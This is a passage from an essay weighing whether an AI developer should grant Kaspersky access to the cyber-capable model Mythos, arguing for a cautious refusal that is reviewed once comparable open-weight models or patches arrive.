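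Rival models strengthen the case for granting access to Mythos only if they reduce the harm that access would add proportionally more than the benefit. If a rival model could already provide half the benefit and half the harm, access to Mythos would add only the other half of each. The ratio between them would stay the same, and the decision would matter less.

That could well happen. A spy agency would prefer a model that nobody logs, so once it had a good open-weight model, it would gain little from Kaspersky's access to a monitored one. Kaspersky's customers might still benefit from the monitored model if it were better at analysing malware. The model's developer would also see some of Kaspersky's work, which it couldn't do if Kaspersky used a downloaded model.

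Until then, a refusal can gain useful time. Anthropic described Project Glasswing as giving defenders a window to fix flaws before similar models reached attackers. A flaw that a vendor leaks early in that window is far more useful to a spy agency than one that any downloaded model could find a year later. This supports a cautious decision now, with a date for reviewing it. A developer that refuses Kaspersky in December 2026 should reconsider once comparable models are freely available, or sooner if most of the serious flaws Mythos has found get fixed.
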